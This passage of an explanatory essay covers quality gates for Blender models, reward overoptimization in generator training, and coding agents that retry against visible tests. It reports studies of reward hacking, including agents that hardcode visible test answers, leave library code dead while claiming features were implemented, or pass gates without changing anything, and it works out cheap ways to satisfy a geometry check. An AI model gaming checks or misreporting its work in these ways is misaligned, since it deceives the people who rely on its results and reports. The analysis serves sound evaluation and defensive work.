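The gate rejected 14 of the 40 examples it applied to, or 35%. This rate shows how strict the gate is but gives little information about how often it is right, which depends on how many of the 40 are bad. If a careful reviewer would call only 5 of them bad, at least 9 of the 14 rejections are false. If the reviewer would call 20 bad, at least 6 bad examples passed. The gate made no errors only if the 14 examples it rejected are exactly the bad ones.

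The project exempted all 14, and there are decent reasons for doing so. A new rule that immediately fails a third of the existing work would block every unrelated change until someone repaired that work, and people would soon switch the rule off. Some of the 14 may also be good examples already. The project teaches Python programming for Blender, and a script that shows how to make one object's rotation drive another's works just as well with two plain cubes. The intended result of such a script is clear code, which a check on appearance doesn't measure.

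But a single exemption for all 14 treats the deliberate cubes and the unfinished models alike. It also discards the project's best evidence about false rejections. In an afternoon, someone could have sorted the 14 failures into models that needed work, models that the gate had wrongly rejected and models that it should never have checked. Many wrong rejections would have meant that the threshold was too strict, and many models of the last kind would have meant that the gate needed a narrower scope.

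After the exemption, nothing in the existing collection can fail. A later report that every example "passes or is exempt" would be informative only about models added since, because the statement was already true on the first day, whether the examples were good or bad. An AI assistant that looks through the repository for a pattern to follow can also easily pick one of the 14 exempt examples and produce a new model that fails the gate.

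Programmers often face the same problem when they add a style checker to old code. A common solution is to record the existing faults and allow no new ones. If a model's share of right-angle edges is 0.9, an exemption would set the ceiling at 0.9 for that check alone, so the model could stay as it is or improve. Each exemption would have a written reason and would end when somebody next changed the model's shape.

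### A box that should pass

The right-angle check is simple enough to test on paper. The calculations here are based on the gate's description, taking the share to be right-angle edges divided by all edges. They do not come from running the gate's code, which may treat some of these cases differently.

An untouched box fails because its share of right-angle edges is 1. Cutting each face once in both directions divides it into four smaller faces. This splits each of the 12 original edges in two, giving 24 right-angle edges, and adds four flat edges inside each of the six faces, giving 24 flat edges. The share of right-angle edges falls to 24 out of 48, or 0.5, and the box passes although its shape hasn't changed.

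A more general formula shows how little cutting the generator needs. If cuts divide the box into a, b and c segments along its three directions, it has 4(a + b + c) right-angle edges and 4(ab + bc + ca) edges in all, so the share is

(a + b + c) / (ab + bc + ca).

A single cut around the middle gives 4/5, which is slightly too high. Two parallel cuts give 5/7, or about 0.71, which is enough.

| Object | Right-angle edges | All edges | Share | Under a 75% ceiling |
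|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched box | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | fails |
| Box with one cut around it | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | fails |
| Box with two parallel cuts around it | 20 | 28 | 0.71 | passes |
| Box cut once across each face in both directions | 24 | 48 | 0.50 | passes |
| Untouched box, each face split into two triangles | 12 | 18 | 0.67 | passes |
| Box with one bevel on every edge | 0 | 48 | 0.00 | passes |
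| Blender's standard 32-sided cylinder | 64 | 96 | 0.67 | passes |

Two of these results can occur without anyone trying to get past the check. Many programs split every face into triangles when they export a model for a game. An untouched box then passes, so the same model could fail before export and pass afterwards. Blender's standard cylinder passes as the program creates it. In practice, a ceiling of 75% mostly detects models made almost entirely of untouched boxes, and it could do that quite well as long as nobody is trying to satisfy it.

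The bevelled box is a more awkward case than the cut box. Bevelling every edge makes a box look better, and the check was presumably meant to encourage that. One bevel applied to every edge brings the share down to zero, the best possible score, but the model is still a box even if the studio asked for a lantern.

The other two checks don't prevent this. Changing the name from Cube to storm_lantern takes one line of code, and the rule about materials doesn't apply to a model in one piece. A one-piece box named storm_lantern, with two cuts or a bevel, therefore appears to pass the whole gate, even if it looks as much like a placeholder as the models that prompted the project to write the gate.

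A model with several parts can also get around the limit if the gate calculates the share of right-angled edges across the whole model. Blender's standard sphere has 992 edges, none of them right-angled. A model made of untouched boxes with one of these spheres hidden inside stays at or below 75% for up to 248 boxes. If the sphere has its own material, the model also satisfies the two-material rule. Calculating the share for each part separately would prevent this, but the gate would then reject a good chest of drawers because of one plain shelf.

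The check can also reject a good model. A simple wooden crate in the background of a scene may have no bevels because the player never gets near it and bevels would add triangles. The crate fails because all its edges are right angles, and the easiest way to get it accepted is to add cuts it doesn't need.

Leaving flat edges out of the calculation would improve the gate. The cut box and the triangulated box would go back to a share of 1, and adding cuts to the crate would no longer make it pass. The bevelled box and the cylinder would still pass, because none of their edges are flat.

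### Four reference models

The project also made a side-by-side comparison with four reference models. This covers the model's appearance, which none of the three checks measures. Someone who sees a renamed box next to a finished model is unlikely to confuse the two, whatever the box's share of right-angle edges.

References also make the standard steadier. A person who has looked at placeholders all day may start to accept slightly better ones, and a fixed set of good models helps prevent this. Comparing a new model with the references can also suggest what to measure next. If the references all have thin parts and openings that the new model lacks, the reviewer could try measuring those features.

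The comparison is weak evidence that the gate works. It comes from one project, and the project's author judged the models, with an interest in finding that the new gate had helped. The comparison was not blinded, so the author knew which models were the references. The author may have judged fairly, but we can't tell from this comparison.

Four good reference models are also too few to show that a check rarely rejects good work. If a check wrongly rejected one good model in ten, all four references would still pass about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). They are more useful for finding a badly wrong threshold, and a candidate threshold that rejects two of them is hardly worth pursuing.

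### Choosing a threshold

For the studio with the lanterns, a reasonable procedure would go as follows.

1. Write down what a person would object to in a bad lantern before choosing anything to measure. "It looks like a placeholder" is too vague, but "the glass and the frame are one solid block" suggests a check.

2. Collect good and bad examples, and have somebody label them without seeing any measurements. The good ones should include awkward cases, such as a very plain lantern and one made from a single material. Thirty good examples are a fair target, because a check that wrongly refuses one good lantern in ten would get through all thirty without a mistake only about 4% of the time. Set a third of the examples aside.

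3. Measure the rest in the form in which the gate will see them, after modifiers and export. If the good and bad values overlap badly, drop the measurement or use it only to flag lanterns for inspection.

4. Decide what each kind of mistake costs. If p is the probability that a lantern with a given value is bad, refusing it makes sense when

 p > cost of a false rejection / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false rejection).

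Suppose a bad lantern takes an hour to find and replace once it is in the game. If an artist can overrule a false rejection in five minutes, the studio should refuse lanterns that have more than about an 8% chance of being bad. If a false rejection instead means spending half an hour remaking the lantern, the figure rises to about 33%. With few examples, the studio can only guess the chance that a lantern is bad, but the calculation still shows whether to set the threshold nearer the good values or the bad ones when there is a gap between them.

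5. Try to pass the check with something useless. Half an hour with a box, a cylinder and a list of Blender commands is enough to find most of what is in the table above. If the cheapest way through leaves the lantern no better, the check may still catch careless work, but a pass shouldn't count as evidence of quality.

6. Run the finished gate on the examples set aside, on a lantern with one deliberate fault for each check, and on values just either side of every limit. If the studio changes a threshold because of the examples it set aside, those examples have become part of the calibration and it needs new ones for the next test.

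7. Run the gate over existing work without blocking anything, and look at every lantern it refuses. Record a reason for each exemption. Keep the examples, their labels and the measured values with the code, so that whoever wants to move the limit in six months can see which lanterns would change sides.

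## Training a generator on its quality score

Developers usually train a generator on its score by *reinforcement learning*. The generator makes several lanterns for one request, a scorer rates each one, and an update to the generator's parameters makes the high-scoring lanterns more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated generator, often thousands of times. Researchers call a score used in this way a *reward*.

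### How a small error grows

A common form of this training compares each lantern only with the others in its group. If a group has rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, with mean r̄ and standard deviation s, lantern i has the *advantage*

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s.

Training makes the generator more likely to produce lanterns like those with a positive advantage and less likely to produce lanterns like those with a negative one. Dividing by s keeps training steady when some requests produce a much wider spread of scores than others, but also discards the size of the differences. The last of four lanterns has an advantage of 1.73 whether the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 or 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81.

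Early in training, a group probably contains both bad and decent lanterns, and even a crude scorer can separate them. Later they are all decent, so the scorer's error accounts for more of the differences in score. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) found this problem in image-generator training. When the scores in a group are close together, tiny differences become large advantages, and the generator optimises for accidental cues.

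Repetition also makes errors matter more. As an idealisation, suppose each update multiplies the probability of every lantern by e^(ηr), where η is the size of the step, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After T updates, the odds between two kinds of lantern have changed by a factor of

e^(ηT × difference in reward).

Now suppose the scorer gives lanterns with garish glass 0.1 points more than equally well-made ones with natural glass, and the generator initially uses garish glass in one lantern in a thousand. The share of lanterns with garish glass is still only 0.3% when ηT reaches 10, but it rises to 13% at 50 and 96% at 100, even though the scorer's error stays at 0.1. Actual training won't follow these figures, because a real update can't adjust each lantern's probability separately, but the share still rises.

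### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate the output at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, optimised against these, and treated the large model's score as the true quality.

They measured how far training had moved the model by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For reinforcement learning, the change in true quality closely followed

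R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α reflects the early gains and β how quickly the errors in the score eat into them. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). As an example, take α = 1 and β = 0.5, and suppose the trained score rises by one point for each unit of d:

| Distance d | Gain in trained score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 7.39 | 0.00 |
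| 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.51 |

After d = 2.72, the output gets worse as its score improves. By 7.39 the generator is no better than it was before training.

Keeping the best-scoring of n outputs gives a similar curve, d(α − βd), with its own values of α and β. The KL divergence is then at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, so a studio that keeps the best of fifty lanterns reaches only about d = 1.7. Reaching d = 10 by selection would take around e¹⁰¹ lanterns. Reinforcement learning needed more distance for the same gain, so distances aren't exactly comparable between the two methods, but training can clearly go much further than a person sorting through a batch.

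The "true quality" in these experiments was a model's score. The curves therefore show how two scorers' ratings diverge, and human ratings might have peaked at a different point.

### Garish images

Image generators show the same pattern, with visible damage. In *Pref-GRPO*, training on HPSv2, a model that predicts which images people prefer, kept raising the HPSv2 score, but the images began to collapse at around step 160, with severely over-saturated colours. Training on another scorer, UnifiedReward, took longer to go wrong. HPSv2's scores within a group were closer together than UnifiedReward's, which fits the explanation based on advantages.

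*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the same generator, Janus-Pro-1B, on different scorers and tracked ratings that each run had not trained on:

| Trained on | What rose | What fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPS, predicted human preference | HPS and aesthetic scores | correct composition, consistency with the request |
| GDino, an object detector | its own score | predicted preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores |
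| ORM, a scorer of how well the image matches the request | its own score | predicted preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores |

The HPS run produced vibrant, often unrealistic backgrounds. The other two runs produced simple scenes with one object in the middle, which presumably makes the object easy to detect. Most of these outside ratings come from other models, which may be flawed, but the visible changes in the images are consistent with the ratings.

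More preference data of the same kind may not remove such biases. *DiT-Reward* (2026) compared two scorers that had learned from the same human preferences but had different architectures. Under matched training settings, they still pushed the generator in different directions, probably because one was better at judging structure and the other at judging whether an image followed its text.

Human ratings are rarer. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that training on PickScore, another model of human preference, tended to lower image quality. The paper's own method trains the scorer along with the generator. It scored about as well on benchmarks as Flow-GRPO, an established training method, but human raters found gains in aesthetics, quality and match to the request, with a 72.4% win rate for aesthetics. Benchmark scores alone would not have shown most of that improvement.

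### The Mesh-Pro reward

Geometry can also supply the reward. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mesh-Pro*, trained a generator that turns a cloud of points on an object's surface into a mesh of mostly four-sided faces, or *quads*. Its reward is

R = 0.1 × rings + lines², if bad faces < 1 and distance < 0.1,

R = 0 otherwise.

A *line* is an open strip of quads. It enters each quad through one edge, leaves through the opposite edge, and stops where the surface ends. A strip that returns to its starting edge is a *ring*. Regular strips are a sign of the orderly layout that lets an artist bend a handle cleanly.

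The number of bad faces and the distance each have an upper limit. The program looks for bad faces by casting rays at the mesh from outside. A ray that hits the back of a face has probably come through a hole, and the faces on the edge of that hole count as bad. The limit is "fewer than one", so no bad faces are allowed. The distance is the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between a point on either shape and the nearest point on the other. Once a mesh is within the distance limit, a closer fit does not improve the score. Mesh-Pro's coordinates run from −0.95 to 0.95, so if the distance uses the same units, parts of a 30 cm lantern can be up to about 1.6 cm out of place.

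The formula sets no upper limit on lines and rings, so splitting faces keeps raising the reward. A flat panel of 10 × 10 quads has 20 lines and receives a reward of 400. Splitting every quad into four gives the same panel 40 lines and a reward of 1,600. In practice, the model's capacity sets the limit, because each training window holds at most 3,072 faces.

The formula also rewards holes. A closed cube of six quads has three rings and scores 0.3. If the top is missing, two of the rings become lines, and the strip count alone would give 2² + 0.1 = 4.1. The ray test reduces this to zero, because rays through the open top hit the inside of the box. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ray test, the share of broken meshes rose substantially, as this calculation would suggest. When they instead removed the reward for lines and rings, output quality fell.

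The ray test misses holes that no ray can enter. An open tube with both ends buried in the lantern's body would pass, and doubling its sides from 8 to 16 would raise the reward for its lengthwise strips from 64 to 256. Counting every open edge would detect the tube, but earlier rewards that did this also penalised good models made of several parts. The paper doesn't describe a generator using buried tubes, but it warns that late in training the reward for strips may lead to gaming, such as unnatural layouts around joints.

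The results depended heavily on how the model writes a mesh as a sequence of symbols. Experts ranked four versions from 0, the worst, to 3:

| | New encoding, before | New encoding, after | Older encoding, before | Older encoding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken meshes | 24% | 22% | 38% | 46% |
| Hausdorff distance | 0.103 | 0.090 | 0.122 | 0.160 |
| Share of quads | 55% | 81% | 72% | 80% |
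| Average expert rank | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Training improved every measure with the new encoding, but with the older one it worsened breakage and distance, the two measures the reward was supposed to keep within limits. One possible reason is that a mesh earns zero whether it misses the limits narrowly or badly, so when all four meshes in a group fail, the generator gets no indication of how to improve.

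The experts still preferred the trained version in both cases. But they were asked to consider mainly breakage and the layout of the faces, which the reward also measures. Their ranking is therefore good evidence about those qualities and weaker evidence about whether a studio could use the model.

### Six views and a mark out of five

*Flow Matching Reinforcement for 3D Mesh Generation via Dynamic Homing Optimization* (Zhou, Ning and colleagues, October 2026) instead uses an AI model's ratings of rendered images. The paper's generator, Flow3D-Pro, makes eight meshes from one reference image. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro receives that image and six views of each mesh, and rates the mesh from 1 to 5 in whole numbers. Its instructions cover fidelity to the image, plausible geometry and alignment with the axes, with the most weight on fidelity. They also list specific faults, such as a colour pattern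 that has become physical grooves.

The maximum reward is 5. Once all eight meshes in a group reach it, none has an advantage and the group no longer changes the generator, whereas a Mesh-Pro mesh can keep gaining strips. Near the maximum, a single point from a judge model can create a large advantage. If seven meshes score 4 and one scores 5, the higher-scoring mesh has an advantage of 2.65.

The two rewards also miss different flaws. Ordinary renders show the surface but not how the faces divide it, so a reward based on them does little to improve the layout an artist needs. They also can't show a dense sphere inside the fuel tank. Mesh-Pro's reward covers the layout, but it assesses whether the result looks like a lantern only by its distance from the target shape.

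The evidence for the six-view reward is fairly good. The researchers tested six versions of the generator on 200 images outside the training set. For each image, three experts ranked the results, which were shown in random order, without knowing which version had made them. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 5 (best), the version before reinforcement learning averaged 1.93, and four versions trained on Gemini's marks, each with a different algorithm, averaged between 2.36 and 4.02. In a separate comparison, the average rank improved with each criterion added, from 0.63 without the reward to 1.46 with fidelity alone, 1.85 with fidelity and plausibility, and 2.06 with all three criteria.

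Some of the other algorithms produced a hand with four fingers, a flame-shaped forehead and a broken staircase. These may be failures to satisfy the reward rather than cases of gaming it, since Gemini's instructions cover such faults. The experts ranked only finished models, so their rankings can't show whether quality had peaked earlier in training.

### Unnatural feet and imaginary surfaces

In *Nabla-R2D3*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 3D generators on scorers made for flat images, by rendering each object from several sides and scoring the pictures. They tested the generators on 60 requests they had not used in training. Training on an aesthetic score raised that score from 4.72 to 6.44, but a measure of how well the object matched its description fell from 34.58 to 25.86. Training on HPSv2 instead raised this measure slightly, to 35.35. HPSv2, unlike the aesthetic score, takes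 the text into account, which probably explains the difference.

Longer training on the aesthetic score raised that score but lowered the text match. After 200 steps, the generator scored 5.29 with a text match of 0.32 (the figures above would be 0.35 and 0.26 on this scale). After 600 steps, it scored 6.24 with a text match of 0.26. When training went on too long, the images gradually lost their natural geometry and meaning. Animals' feet became unnatural under both scorers.

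A third reward was flawed from the start. It used a model that estimates from a colour picture which way each part of the surface faces, and the generator scored well if the object's real surface agreed with this estimate. But the model sometimes inferred shapes that weren't there. In one failure, involving a juice carton with grapes on it, the model may have mistaken printed fruit for raised shapes. Its wrong estimate then guided the generator towards wrong geometry. The generator was correctly following the score, so a more capable one would have reproduced the error more faithfully.

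Liu and colleagues also tried a reward that compares the object's surface directions with its own depth and needs no outside estimator. This removes the imaginary grapes but checks only whether the object is consistent with itself, so a consistent teapot would score well even if the studio had asked for a lantern.

### Stopping, staying close and combining scores

*Early stopping* means ending training before quality falls. Deciding when to stop requires a person or an independent measure, not the trained score, since HPSv2's score was still rising when the images collapsed. For their pictures, Liu and colleagues used the highest-scoring saved versions without significant signs of overfitting. A studio could save its generator every 20 steps and have someone rate lanterns from each version without knowing which version made them.

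*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that stopping early limits the damage but leaves the faulty score in place. Stopping early also works poorly for the juice carton, because that score rewarded changes in the wrong direction from the first step.

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximises

average reward − λ × KL divergence.

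In the ideal case, the best solution multiplies each lantern's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales. A scoring error of 0.1 can change the odds by at most a factor of e^(0.1/λ), however long training lasts. The share of garish lanterns rises from 0.1% to only 0.7% with λ = 0.05, but again reaches 96% with λ = 0.01. The penalty limits real improvements in the same way, so a strong penalty also prevents useful learning.

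Zhou and colleagues found both effects with a related penalty in Flow3D-Pro. ULIP, an automatic measure of how well a shape matches its image, was 0.144 before reinforcement learning. Training without the penalty lowered it to 0.140, and the generator tended to produce degenerate shapes. ULIP rose to 0.149 with a penalty of strength 1 and to 0.146 with a penalty of strength 5. Experts ranked the three trained versions in the same order.

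In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, however, a penalty did not measurably improve true quality at a given distance from the original model, and its effect resembled early stopping. The two results are compatible, because a penalty can keep the model from moving too far in a fixed number of training steps without improving its quality at a given distance.

A penalty also gives little protection against faults that the original model already makes often. The generator that doubled its surfaces in 4% of lanterns could double them in every lantern with a KL divergence of only ln 25, or about 3.2. If it had originally doubled them in one lantern in a million, the divergence would be 13.8.

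Combining scorers can prevent a gain in one quality from making up for a loss in another. *Mesh-RFT* (2025) made eight meshes from each point cloud and compared them in pairs. It counted one mesh as better only if it had fewer open edges in proportion to its size, a better layout of faces and a smaller distance from the target. This avoids choosing weights for the measures but leaves many pairs unused. If the three measures were unrelated, only about 7 of the 28 pairs would qualify.

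Training on distance alone reduced the distance from 0.320 to 0.292 but lowered the layout score from 76.5 to 75.7. Training on the combined rule reduced the distance to 0.263 and raised the layout score to 77.9. The share of user preference rose from 30% for the original model to 32% with distance alone and 35% with the combined rule. This is a smaller change than one might expect from the measurements.

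For image generators, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found that combining HPS with the object detector only partly reduced the problem, because biases from each scorer remained. *NormGuard* (2026) lists several newer remedies, including larger reward models and detectors aimed at photorealism. *Pref-GRPO* replaces separate scores with comparisons between pairs of images, and its generator kept its original style without collapsing. Comparisons prevent tiny score gaps from becoming large advantages, but they don't correct a consistent bias in the comparing model. If that model always chose the more colourful of two images, the generator would still learn to make garish images.

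## Letting an agent see the checks and retry

An agent can adapt to a gate within a single job, without training. It writes a modelling script, runs the gate, reads the result and revises the script until the lantern passes or the tries run out. Programmers now routinely set up coding agents this way. According to Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify*, a guide to working with such agents, a task is finished only once the agent has confirmed that the tests ran without errors. The user can ask for this in the prompt, set it as a goal that a separate evaluator checks after every step, or attach a *stop hook*, which makes passing the test the condition for stopping.

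### What an agent learns from a failure

Suppose the lantern has 4,112 triangles and the minimum is 5,000. The gate could return "fail", "fail: triangle count" or "4,112 triangles, at least 5,000 required". With the first message, the agent has to guess which of several checks the lantern failed. With the second, it knows what to change but not by how much. With the third, it can add exactly 888 triangles, but none of the messages includes the studio's goal of visible detail.

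Hiding the limits from the agent only slows it down. If the minimum triangle count is a whole number between 1 and 10,000 and the agent can produce any count, it can find the minimum within 14 tries by halving the remaining range each time.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) tried this kind of loop on 220 software repairs that had failed a set of automatically generated tests. After revision, 22 passed those tests, but 14 of the 22 failed the hidden tests. When the model received only a pass or fail flag, fewer of its repairs passed the generated tests, but slightly fewer passed the hidden tests too, so the detailed feedback had helped produce correct repairs as well as ones that only satisfied the generated tests.

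Agents don't always act on what they learn. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 misses. In at least 43 of them, a test that failed in grading had already appeared in the agent's own test output, and it was still failing the last time it appeared there.

### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose a bad lantern has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If an agent makes 20 independent tries and all of them are bad, the chance that at least one passes is

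1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A gate that stops 19 out of 20 bad lanterns still accepts a bad one in almost two-thirds of the jobs where the agent never makes a good lantern. To cut that share to 5%, the gate would have to pass only about one bad lantern in 390.

Retrying does much less harm on easy jobs, because the agent soon makes a good lantern and the loop ends. Suppose there are 50 easy jobs, where half of all tries produce a good lantern, and 50 hard jobs, where none do. The gate passes every good lantern and 5% of the bad ones.

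| Tries allowed | Good lanterns accepted | Bad lanterns accepted | Bad share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 46 | 14 | 23% |
| 20 | 48 | 34 | 42% |

By the tenth try, almost no easy jobs remain, and 98% of the lanterns that pass on that try are bad. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programming tasks. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes were more likely among the harder ones that remained. When false passes counted against the result, further attempts soon did more harm than good. A studio can record how many tries each lantern took and inspect the late passes first.

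The 64% figure depends on the tries being independent, which they often aren't. According to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), errors in model-written code cluster, whereas human errors are more scattered. If all 20 lanterns have the same fault and the gate responds to it the same way each time, they all pass or all fail, and the chance of a false pass stays at 5%.

An average can mislead in the same direction. The 5% may come from a check that passes half of all bad lanterns in one job out of ten and none in the other nine. Twenty tries would then produce a false pass in about 10% of jobs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* attributes much of the problem to a subset of tasks with poor tests.

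Feedback from failed checks makes a false pass more likely on the next try. If each failure message raises that chance by five percentage points, from 5% on the first try to 10% on the second and so on, the chance of at least one false pass is 56% within five tries and 97% within ten. An agent that is told it is 888 triangles short may need only one more try to pass.

### Better scores from longer searches

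*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this loop on large programs. Agents built 30 systems, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel, and could run tests of individual features as they worked. Held-back tests then checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-back test might need all three in one query. The specification already required such combinations, and a reference version of each system passed both sets of tests.

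Almost every agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests. One database passed all of them but only 35% of the held-back tests, because its separately written parts didn't share information about the columns. The gap between visible and held-back scores tended to grow with program size. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

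Extra steps did not reliably close the gap between visible and held-back test scores, and sometimes widened it. Keeping the candidate with the best visible score could discard better work. In one run, an agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-back ones. The search instead selected a candidate that reproduced stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of those and none of the held-back ones. Deliberate exploits like this were rare, and much less common than features that worked separately but not together.

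More visible tests helped with some systems. Adding tests of combined features cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's gap grew by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. Weaker models had larger gaps, perhaps partly because they couldn't build the harder combinations at all. Whether the cause was reward hacking or inability, the visible score overstated their work.

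### A working demo and a dead library

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, varied whether agents could see the checks and examined what they built. They tested the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each agent had to rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, a collection of interface components, in a different web framework. The result had to be a *library*, a set of parts that other programmers could use in their own pages. The original table's code served as the specification, so an agent could read it to settle any doubt about the required behaviour.

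The researchers had 222 browser tests that compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. Browser tests can only check a library through a page that uses it, so these ran on a demo page. A demo built on a good library would pass them all, but so would a demo with its own code for everything and no library behind it.

Each agent did three runs at each of three levels of access to the tests, for 18 runs in all. At the first level, the agent had no access, and the researchers ran the tests afterwards. At the second, it could run the tests but was told to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal". The third level kept the access but removed this warning and some other guidance. Agents with access saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

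| Access to the tests | Agent | Scores out of 222 | Library parts dead or absent, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Yes, with the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Yes, with the warning | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Yes, without the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Yes, without the warning | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

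The last column comes from Ma and colleagues' audit of the code, which covered four parts of the table: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation. For each part, they checked whether the library contained working code and whether the demo called it. They counted the library's part as dead if the demo used its own copy instead, and as absent if the library had no such code or could only display the part. Of the 48 parts across the 12 runs with access, 12 were dead and 8 were absent.

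They confirmed this by replacing library code with code that did nothing and rerunning the tests. None of the 12 dead parts affected the tests. In one GPT run with a perfect score, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. The same change to a Claude library that the demo did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

Of the 12 runs with access, 7 left at least one part dead or absent, 5 of them by the GPT agent. One of these runs produced a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, though the agent's closing message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the things it had implemented. The exception was the GPT run that scored 161, in which the agent never ran the tests, finished in about nine minutes and delivered a real but incomplete library, much like the runs without access.

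Without access to the checks, the agents left between 33 and 74 behaviours missing, though their low scores at least showed that the work was unfinished. They had written their own tests, but these covered small pieces of code and not what happens when somebody clicks or drags.

The best deliverables also came from runs with access. The Claude agent scored 222 with every audited part of the library in use in four of its six runs with access. Its runs with access took far longer, at 65 to 221 minutes compared with 17 to 27 for those without. Even the four good libraries lacked things the tests didn't measure. None of the six Claude runs with access included the file needed to publish the library or any of the agent's own tests, while all three without access included that file and 10 or 11 test files.

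With two agents, one task and three runs at each level, the experiment can't show how common the problem is. Its design also produces part of the contrast in the last column. Agents without access delivered no demo, so the researchers wrote one for each library and made it call the library's code. This ruled out dead parts in those runs, but parts could still be missing. One of the six libraries had no code for moving around with the arrow keys, yet the audit counts it as sound. The researchers' demos also affected the scores, and correcting a mistake in one lowered that run's score from 170 to 148.

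An agent can finish a task and still score low on tests it hasn't seen. Aggarwal (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two judge models to look for hidden tests that require details missing from the task description. The judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs, and 35% in its successor, SWE-bench Pro. Relaxing the tests on the flagged tasks allowed 61% of 2,186 failed repairs to pass. This objection applies less to *Building to the Test*, because the agents could look up every detail in the original.

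The behaviour is gaming in the sense used here, because the demo passed without using the library the user had asked for. Ma and colleagues don't call it reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and the agents couldn't read the tests' code. They leave open whether training on test results produced the behaviour. The tests didn't check that the demo calls the library, but an audit of this kind could add that fairly simple check after the agent has finished.

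### Full coverage and empty tests

Agents also write tests, and a gate then has to check whether the tests are any good. GitAuto, which sells an AI agent for writing tests, had a pipeline that flagged weak test files and assigned the agent to improve them. Nishio's *Zero Changes Passed Our Quality Gate* describes one file with 100% line coverage, meaning the tests ran every line of the code. The tests checked only that the function returned something, and it always returned an object, so they could not fail. They would still have passed if the function had been replaced with one that returned an empty object.

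GitAuto's gate checked changed files for style errors, type errors and failing tests. The agent reported that there was nothing to improve and changed no files, so the gate found no errors and the task passed, much as an empty 3D file violates no prohibitions.

GitAuto then told the agent what useless tests look like and added a model's assessment of test quality, which runs after the cheaper checks. Its gate now also rejects an agent's first attempt to finish without making changes, but accepts the second in case the original warning was wrong. This avoids an endless loop, but an agent can still pass by trying to finish twice without changing anything. This is one company's account of its own product, and it gives no figures for how often it happened.

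Line coverage measures the share of lines that the tests run, and *branch coverage* the share of outcomes they reach at each decision in the code. Neither measures whether the tests check the results. *Mutation testing* comes closer to measuring this. A program makes copies of the code, plants one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails, the suite has caught that fault. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) defines the *mutation score* as the percentage of faulty copies caught, excluding those that behave the same as the original.

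For example, a one-line function might accept a lantern if 5,000 ≤ n and n ≤ 10,000, where n is the triangle count. A tester could plant four faults in it: make it always accept, make it always refuse, change "and" to "or", and change the first "≤" to "<".

| Tests | Line coverage | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 gives some answer | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| 7,000 passes | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| 7,000 passes, 4,000 fails | 100% | 3 of 4 |
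| 7,000 passes, 4,000 fails, 5,000 passes | 100% | 4 of 4 |

This applies the known-bad test to a test suite, using a program to make the bad examples. The last row still misses a fault at the upper limit because nobody planted one there.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that line coverage was nearly always close to 100%, while mutation scores varied widely. The correlation between them was only 0.11, partly because coverage varied so little. For the same reason, a minimum coverage requirement couldn't have separated the good suites from the bad ones. Longer suites tended to catch slightly fewer faults, with a correlation of −0.39 between mutation score and lines of test code. *Mind the Gap* (2023) found that in Java projects, coverage and mutation score agreed well where coverage was low but often diverged where it was high.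 A large gap between them indicates code that the tests run but barely check.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) examined tests that each caught a planted fault no other test had caught. Of these, 49% added no line coverage, so an agent working only to increase coverage would have had no reason to write them.

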